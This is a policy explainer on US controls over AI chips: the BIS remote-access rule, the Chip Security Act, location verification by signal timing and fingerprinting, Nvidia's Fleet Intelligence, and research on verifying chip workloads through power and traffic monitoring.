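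BIS has a reasonable argument when a Chinese company arranged the purchase, or when a supplier shipped chips for a data centre built to serve one Chinese customer, because those chips are "for" that company in ordinary English. The argument is much weaker when a data centre found a Chinese tenant after its chips had arrived. The phrase "for an entity" also contains no 50% threshold, and BIS's advice that computing capacity was not an export had been public for years.

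A separate dispute concerns whether BIS had the authority to issue parts of the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods, software and technology. Refusing to license a chip because of how the buyer will use it is a familiar use of that power, but requiring a Malaysian company to get an American licence to rent out a chip it already owns comes closer to regulating a service. BIS answers that the change of use is itself a transfer of the chip, but it had also supported a bill to give it clearer authority.

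That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would expand the 2018 law to cover access through cloud services. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025, telling Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. The House has passed it, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, but it had not become law by early December 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

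WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule unless Congress passes the bill. The lobbying for the bill makes it harder to claim that the law was clear in 2023, but it does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have. Congress could settle the question for future rentals by passing the bill, but how the law applied to past rentals would still depend on what "for an entity" meant at the time.

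### How industry and governments responded

Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Days before the rule's release, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in foreign data centres. If they were rushing to get it, the rule probably restricts something they need.

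China's foreign ministry called the American rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect China's interests, without saying how. Singapore said it was studying the details and discussing ways for its companies to keep trusted access to the chips (Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*).

Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Governments had a strong reason to cooperate because, under the BIS rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter export controls.

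Investors were already nervous. Three days before the rule's release, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported bankers' claims that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped. The effect on the wider economy looks much smaller. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case it considered, in which operations suffer for six months and developers postpone a quarter of current construction.

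### Who checks the customers

BIS has left most of the checking to companies. The data centre screens its customers, the chip supplier collects the results, and BIS can ask to see them. BIS has so few officers in Asia that it could hardly have done the screening itself. Most data centres will have billing records that show how much capacity a customer rents, so the threshold is fairly easy for an honest operator to apply.

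Identifying the real customer may be harder. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for someone else's machines, and may not know who uses them. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), an analyst adds that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators. A supplier that asks an operator for customer details may therefore be asking it to break a contract.

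The Malaysian government could help, but its trade ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China when the rule took effect. It plans to make operators disclose how many controlled chips they import and how much electricity they use. A wider data-centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027, which may be after the American deadline in February.

Local cooperation can give American officials access they would not otherwise have. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site. Even with this access, BIS took until November 2026 to add the company to the Entity List.

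The rule differs more from the customer checks proposed in 2023 than its due-diligence language suggests. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to identify every customer renting enough compute to train a leading model, and to report high-risk ones to the government. They would have required licences only for companies on the Entity List. BIS now requires a licence for large rentals to any Chinese company, with a much lower computing-power threshold than Egan and Heim proposed, and puts the first duty on the chip supplier. BIS does not require reports about training runs, so officials could know how many chips a company rents without learning what it is building.

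The rule also doesn't cover chips in data centres in the United States, because it applies to exports and to changes of use in foreign countries, as the National Law Review explains. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the department appears never to have finished it. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence, but it could still rent them in Virginia.

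## Checking where a chip is

The American rules on exports and on rented chips both depend on where a chip is. But as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers), BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald proposed sending inspectors to check a random sample of chips. Location verification would do part of this remotely, by timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server.

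Location verification has come closer to use than any other technical check that researchers have proposed for AI chips. In 2024 it was an idea in a think-tank paper. By early December 2026, Nvidia had announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run software that verifies where their chips are, and congressional leaders had agreed to include a chip-tracking bill in the annual defence package.

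### How travel time limits distance

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne (2024) described how timing a signal could support export controls. They rejected GPS because satellite signals are unreliable inside data centres and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that can fake them. Methods that use phone masts or wifi typically need an extra antenna and rely on networks with a long history of attacks. Timing a signal gives a much rougher position but is harder to fake, because no signal can travel faster than light.

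The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that the server has never used before.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from a device with that chip's key. A recording of an earlier reply would fail, because the number is new.
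4. The server converts the time between challenge and reply into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways:

Maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables bend, routers add delays and the chip takes time to sign its reply. An owner can also delay the reply, but that only increases the calculated maximum distance, so it can't make a chip in China appear to be in Japan.

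Brass and Aarne use real network measurements to show what happens if a Japanese company buys a chip and either installs it in Tokyo or resells it to a buyer in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

| Chip's location | True distance from Osaka | Round trip | Maximum distance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | About 400 km | 9.33 ms | 933 km |
| Shanghai | About 1,360 km | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km |

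A circle with a radius of 933 km around Osaka includes part of North Korea but not China, and Brass and Aarne think a chip in North Korea could hardly reply so fast over that country's poor connections. The larger circle includes most of China, but also all of Japan. The slow reply therefore means that the chip could be in China and that someone should investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Shanghai.

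How well this works depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could rule out China for any chip that replied within 19 milliseconds. An honest data centre in the same city should manage that easily. A server in Seoul would need a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule out the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 km away. A server in Gdansk, Poland, would need one within 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, a Russian territory about 100 km away. The method therefore suits Malaysia, an important smuggling route, better than it suits Russia's immediate neighbours.

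### False alarms, private cables and silent chips

Reply time is often a poor measure of distance. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A chip with a connection like that would fail the test even if its reported location were true.

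False alarms also increase if the regulator guards against faster links. Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with such a link could beat the fibre limit. Using the higher speed in the formula prevents this but increases the Tokyo chip's maximum distance to about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. Brass and Aarne thought, based on experiments with real measurements, that perhaps more than half of such checks on honest chips would fail. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an independent exercise posted on LessWrong, also identifies frequent false alarms as a problem. Placing more servers close to data centres would help, since a server in Tokyo would get a much faster reply from the Tokyo chip.

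Brass and Aarne also worry about "dark fibre", spare cable that a company can lease for its own use to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. They estimate that leasing it for the roughly 100 km between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A private cable shouldn't defeat the formula above, which already assumes a straight cable with no other delays. It becomes a threat if a regulator wants a more precise position and subtracts the delays it expects on an ordinary connection.

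For the same reason, finding an unknown chip is harder than confirming that a chip is outside China. An owner can shift a chip's apparent position by delaying replies to some servers more than others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study in which such delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going unnoticed. They recommend adding the check that a chip is outside China as soon as possible and leave the harder problem of finding unknown chips for further research.

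No version of the check can locate a chip that does not reply. A smuggler can keep chips offline and still use them for training, and is unlikely to install new tracking software on chips that lack it. A missing reply does not prove smuggling, because chips also break down or sit in storage. But BIS's few officers in Asia could use missing replies to decide which buyers to visit first. A sudden, lasting change in a chip's reply time could also be a reason to visit.

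Cost should not be a serious obstacle. Brass and Aarne expected a few dozen servers to be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in September 2025, cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers near major data centres. Each would cost about $25,000 a year, roughly the purchase price of one H100, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

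### Identifying a chip without a key

The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracts the key and copies it to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can answer the server's challenges on time and with valid signatures while the chip works in Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's system for protecting these keys is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They might extract a key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. Each chip should have its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might be too much work for a small reseller, but possibly not for a government.

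Their alternative is to identify a chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. An AI chip contains many processing units that work in parallel. The test program runs one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each unit. Each thread adds 1 to a shared counter as soon as it can, and the program records the order in which the threads reach the counter. This order differs slightly from chip to chip, and the results of many rounds form a fingerprint.

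Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds, which are numbers that determine which threads race and how long each waits, and store the resulting fingerprints. A server could later send the chip one of these seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one. Each check needs an unused seed, because otherwise the owner could record the answer and replay it after moving the chip.

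In May 2026, Tee and Happel reported a test on 24 Nvidia H200s accessed through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and matched the other two against the records of all 24 chips. A single run identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

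These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs goes down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. Across 100,000 chips, that would mean 1,500 mistakes in every round of checks. Telling 100,000 chips apart is also harder than telling 24 apart, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip to do it.

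Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the round trips from Osaka to Tokyo and Shanghai differ by only 39 milliseconds, or about 1.3% of the run time. If the owner makes the program run 1.3% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, that can hide a move from Tokyo to Shanghai. Ordinary variation in run time of the same size would have a similar effect. To place a chip within 1,000 km, the server would need an estimate of the run time accurate to within about 10 milliseconds, or 0.3%.

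The server has to check the timing as well as use the fingerprint to identify the chip. Otherwise, a decoy in Malaysia could forward the seed to the real chip in China and pass on its answer.

Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not shown whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate the chip or find a faster way to run the program. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an attacker who had broken one could not be sure which would come next.

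Registration would also take a long time. Daily checks over five years would use 1,825 seeds. With eight stored runs per seed, as in the test, the manufacturer would need almost 12 hours to register each chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version with support from both parties. The bill called for location checks on advanced chips without specifying the method. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification, according to Transformer.

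The original bill gave the industry 180 days to comply. Critics said major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, of the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. If so, the change is mostly to software and, by one IAPS estimate, could take as little as six months. Developers had already demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

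In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the tracking requirements and first review whether they were feasible. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

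The committee passed a revised bill that month. Its main provision, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says that within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips going abroad, so that it could reliably check whether anyone had diverted them. The department could choose software, a hardware feature or something as simple as periodic audits at the buyer's site, but it would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill became law.

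That wording addresses much of the association's objection, because the department could not require a method that did not yet work. It may also exclude better methods still in development, such as fingerprinting. The association had a stronger case in calling the technology untested, at least against smugglers. A demonstration on a cooperative owner's H100 shows that the timing works, but not how well the system would work against someone trying to cheat it.

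Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date could move evidence off the site beforehand, or perhaps borrow chips to replace missing ones. The criticism is sensible, and the Commerce Department could address it in the detailed rules.

The method matters more than the deadline. The options include inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves. Sworn statements are the weakest, since a front company that lied to buy the chips would presumably lie again. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The magazine also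 considered them the hardest to evade. The cost finding is plausible, because one server can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling.

In November 2026, the Megaspeed scandal renewed the push to pass the bill. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to include it in the final text. The version that the House had passed contained no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), so its inclusion depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

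Those negotiations appear to have succeeded. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland cites people who said that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bill, and that the bill had changed little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence package and Congress had not passed it. The tracking requirement will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

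### What Nvidia and China objected to

Nvidia's public case focused on security. In August 2025, it said chips should have no "kill switches" or backdoors (hidden ways for someone other than the owner to disable or access them), because hackers would find and exploit them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's view that no secret backdoor is "good".

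The statement was partly a response to China, where authorities had questioned the security of Nvidia's chips that summer. Transformer reports that the American tracking bill appeared to have added to their concern. Nvidia had to reassure Chinese customers that the US government could not use its chips against them.

The argument is weak as a technical objection to location checks. A chip can sign a random number without giving anyone access to its data or the power to switch it off, and the Chip Security Act requires neither. New code that communicates with an outside server could contain flaws, but so could the monitoring software that large data centres already use.

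Nvidia's commercial concern is more serious. Foreign buyers who distrust the government that ordered a location check may not care how it differs technically from a backdoor. Some might turn to Huawei, even though its chips were well behind Nvidia's when the dispute began. The concern will matter most in countries where a usable alternative exists, since buyers who want the best chips may have little choice but to buy Nvidia's.

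Accounts conflict on whether Nvidia thought chip location checks were feasible. Former congressional staff told Semafor that in 2025 the company had said that locating its chips was impossible without entirely new technology and that any tracking would be easy to fake, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). But Representative Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions about the bill, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account when asked, according to Newsroom America.

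Foster sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as workable. His remark is also less specific than it sounds, because a company can comply with parts of the bill through inspections, without any signal from the chip. But other evidence suggests Nvidia thought tracking was possible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia then released software that could show where its chips were.

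The warning that location signals can be faked has held up better, given the problems with extracted keys and private cables. It is a reason to combine the signals with surprise inspections, but it doesn't justify leaving BIS with no information.

The value of tracking also depends on what the US government wants to prevent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if Washington still cares about limiting China's access to chips. The US later approved H200 sales to China, which made it fair to question whether it does, but tracking could still help find the newer Blackwell chips that China is not allowed to buy.

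### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It mainly let customers monitor the temperature, power use and performance of their chips. Customers installed a program on their own servers that sent the data to an Nvidia cloud service. The software could also show where each chip was running, but it could not disable a chip. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because anyone with something to hide could decline to use it.

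Nvidia made the service generally available free of charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). By early November, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that enrolment was otherwise voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

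The requirement became broader on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, when Nvidia announced that it would make some cloud companies outside the US run Fleet Intelligence. The rule applies to "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software will verify which chips a company has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they are authorised to be, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

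Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that the company did not say how many chips the requirement should cover, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the tool covers. Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more than 100,000 chips.

The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but the announcement did not extend it to all of Nvidia's customers, so the software appears to remain voluntary for most other buyers. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor, and such a company may never run a cloud service.

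The software's protection also varies with the age of the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software can cryptographically confirm the identity and configuration of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's two newest generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it can't confirm those chips' identity and configuration in this way. Data from Hopper chips is therefore harder to trust, because the owner controls the server the software runs on.

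Nvidia has not given a start date for the audits or explained exactly how it would verify locations. Tom's Hardware earlier described software that estimated a chip's position partly from network delays, similar to Brass and Aarne's method, but Nvidia has not confirmed that audits will rely on it. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company also has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses an audit. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to that customer, as it did with Megaspeed, but the customer would already have the chips it had bought.

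## Checking what a chip is used for

A chip can pass every location check and still be used to train a secret model. Workload verification would close that gap by checking what the chip is computing, but it is much further from use than location verification.

Location checks rely on a physical limit, the speed of light, but no physical limit distinguishes permitted computing from forbidden computing. Shavit noted in 2023 that both can run on identical hardware and differ only in code and data, which companies guard as trade secrets. A chip can also switch tasks within seconds, so occasional checks provide little evidence of how it is used between them.

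Training leaves a physical trace. Unlike running a finished model (inference), it involves adjusting the model's parameters, and this extra work uses energy, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: measuring how much computing a job uses, recognising what kind of job it is, and confirming details such as its training data. By early December 2026, cloud companies could measure how much computing customers did on rented chips, and in laboratory tests researchers could usually recognise training jobs. Nobody had shown how to confirm the details of a large training run without seeing its code and data.

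### What cloud companies' records show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a regulator could use records that cloud companies already keep. Bills show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. In six interviews for the paper, compute providers said they often also collect data on power use, traffic between machines and how busy each chip is.

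The provider can convert chip-hours into operations, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. A customer with 20,000 H100s for 60 days could perform at most about 1.03 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold in the American state laws. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the total would be only about 4.1 × 10^25. Counters on the chips could show which figure is closer, but even with an exact total, the provider couldn't tell whether the customer ran one large job or fifty small ones.

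Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask large customers what they are doing and compare the answers with their usage. Steady work on tens of thousands of linked chips, with little internet traffic, would suggest training. The provider would investigate if a customer's usage didn't match its answer.

Few customers would need this attention. The paper estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Its own assumption that the chips run at 34% of peak speed implies about 38,000, which is still more than nearly all customers would use.

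The method assumes that the provider is honest and independent of the developer. It can't check a developer that owns its data centres, because that developer keeps its own records. For the same reason, Ansari rates provider records as strongly suited to domestic regulation but of limited use for a treaty.

### Recognising training from power and activity

Both Ansari and Heim et al. cite research in which software classified jobs with 95% accuracy. The software was trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. The two sources describe different tasks, however. Ansari says the software identified AI training, while Heim et al. say it distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures.

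The users in that research were not trying to hide anything. Researchers had mostly generated the labelled examples themselves on a few types of hardware, and real data centres would be more varied. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs are forbidden and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job:

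- Forbidden jobs caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Permitted jobs wrongly flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The classifier flags 9 or 10 of the forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. That share falls as forbidden jobs become rarer.

Rahman and Tajdari got better results in June 2026. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. A classifier using these readings was 98.2% accurate overall. It recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs as training.

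| Classifier | Forbidden jobs caught, out of 10 | Permitted jobs flagged, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right either way | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| Two independent checks, each 95% right, that must agree | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |

The second row is for a rule that forbids all training and permits everything else. The last row shows how much a second check helps if the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

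Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and then improving the classifier. It caught most new disguises, but its accuracy on the hardest ones was between 43% and 87%. This was progress, because Ansari had written two months earlier that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

The results also assume that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones, and even a better classifier would not detect this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping their own current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models the classifier had not been trained on. The step in which the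 chip updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognise.

The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on any three of them recognised the remaining one at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases, but only 48% to 88% of the time in the hardest case. Adding a rule aimed at the parameter update raised the rate in the hardest case to at least 98%. They tested a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to install the probe and keep it safe.

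*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach in November. Its software learned what permitted work looked like on one H200 and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

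At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish the rate. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors make those recordings, the software may learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training runs, which would expose some of these failures but not all.

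Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter on a building's power supply would be enough. During training, thousands of chips compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats roughly once a second. Their detector looks for the cycle and uses a technique from sonar to track it as it speeds up or slows down.

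In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

None of these power readings came from a real data centre. The method also relies on a rhythm in power use, and other kinds of work can have a similar one. The method's practical advantage is that the meter needs only two readings a second and can sit outside the owner's control.

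Power recordings might also limit how much computing an owner can hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a given recording. For a law based on training FLOP, such a limit could be more useful than a label of "training" or "inference".

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

A hidden training run is of little use to its owner if the results can't leave the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore designed a device that would sit on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. It is intended for data centres that serve AI models to customers, and works as follows:

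1. The device overwrites technical details in the traffic that could carry a hidden message, and sends the data on a fixed schedule so that timing cannot carry one either.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The owner stores the contents.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
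4. The facility confirms that the data match the hashes and checks them against the owner's declared work, without showing the data to the inspectors.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. As with Shavit's chip inspections, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records.

The hardest design problem was trust, because the owner would fear that a device made by the inspectors was stealing secrets, and the inspectors would fear that one made by the owner was sending false reports. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, glass splitters copy the light in the optical cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without interfering. When the device needs a random number, each side secretly commits to one, both reveal theirs, and the device combines them, so neither side can control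 the result.

The design has a serious remaining leak. An AI model's answers vary slightly in ways that inspectors cannot fully predict, and an owner could use the variation to smuggle data out. Even if inspectors re-run the answers to check them, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

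200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

A one-terabyte model could leave in less than three days in the worst case, where every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer.

Nobody had built the device when the paper came out in June 2026. It would also need guards or sensors to make sure no other cable or transmitter connected the cluster to the outside. Because it would monitor only the connections, it couldn't stop a hidden computation whose results were small enough to get through.

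### Re-running declared work

The traffic records are useful only if someone can check that the declared computation produced them. In 2023, Shavit proposed repeating parts of a training run on a cluster that both sides trusted, and researchers have since applied the idea to inference. An inspector runs the declared model on a recorded question and compares the new answer with the recorded one.

Re-runs are hard to compare with the original because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in an order that may depend on which other requests they are handling. An honest re-run can therefore differ slightly from the original, and a cheat can escape detection by staying within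 the tolerance the inspector allows.

This problem has become smaller. According to Cankaya and colleagues, work from 2025 showed that inference can be repeated exactly on the same type of hardware with the same software and grouping of requests. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this for one of its leading models, reportedly with little loss of speed. Owners would still have to log these settings, and inspectors would need matching hardware or an accurate simulation of it.

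An inspector can reduce the computing needed by repeating only a sample of a training run. Suppose the inspector divides the run into 1,000 equal stretches and the developer has falsified a tenth of them. Repeating 30 stretches chosen at random gives a 96% chance of including at least one falsified stretch. For a run as large as the one that trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model, repeating 30 stretches would take 1,000 H100s about 33 days at the useful speed assumed earlier.

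Re-running can show that the owner did the declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the inspector also needs a reliable figure for how much computing the cluster could have performed. For training, the problem of convincing forgeries that Shavit raised also remains. Ansari found in 2026 that the existing methods were not provably secure and that no system could handle the largest runs without excessive cost.

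### A guarded processor beside the chip

A more ambitious approach would have the hardware keep records and enforce limits. The best-known design is FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described in April 2025. It puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. Ansari explains that all instructions and data to and from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record hashes of the training data and produce signed reports for a regulator.

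The processor could also enforce a licence for a fixed number of operations. At the useful speed assumed earlier, an allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days. A regulator that gave each of 16,000 chips this allowance would know that they could perform at most 1.6 × 10^25 operations in total before the owner asked for more. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

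Engineers could put similar functions in the chip itself. Petrie has proposed spreading up to 10,000 security blocks across it, each of which would stop part of the chip from working once its allowance ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Adapting the H100's existing activity counters would be cheaper, but they are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest of these options to defeat.

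FlexHEG's designers were confident that some version was feasible, but said early versions "may need to compromise on security". Nobody had built or attacked a working FlexHEG device by the time of Ansari's April 2026 survey. It was also unclear how much the second processor would slow the chip.

The H100 already has a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that can prove which software it is running without revealing the data. A developer could use one to show, for example, that a model had passed a safety test. Ansari reports that these environments did not yet work across several AI chips, whereas large training runs use thousands.

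### How ready the methods are

Ansari graded the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some have two grades because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Customer identity checks, location checks by software, chip registries |
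| Needs research and development | Operation counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG, off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | Approval of a training run by several governments' cryptographic keys, limits on connections between chips |

The methods most needed for a treaty are generally the least mature. A domestic regulator can order a cloud company to hand over its records, but rival governments would need evidence that neither could fake. But Ansari also counts physical inspection and control of chipmaking equipment among the core treaty methods, and these are much closer to use.

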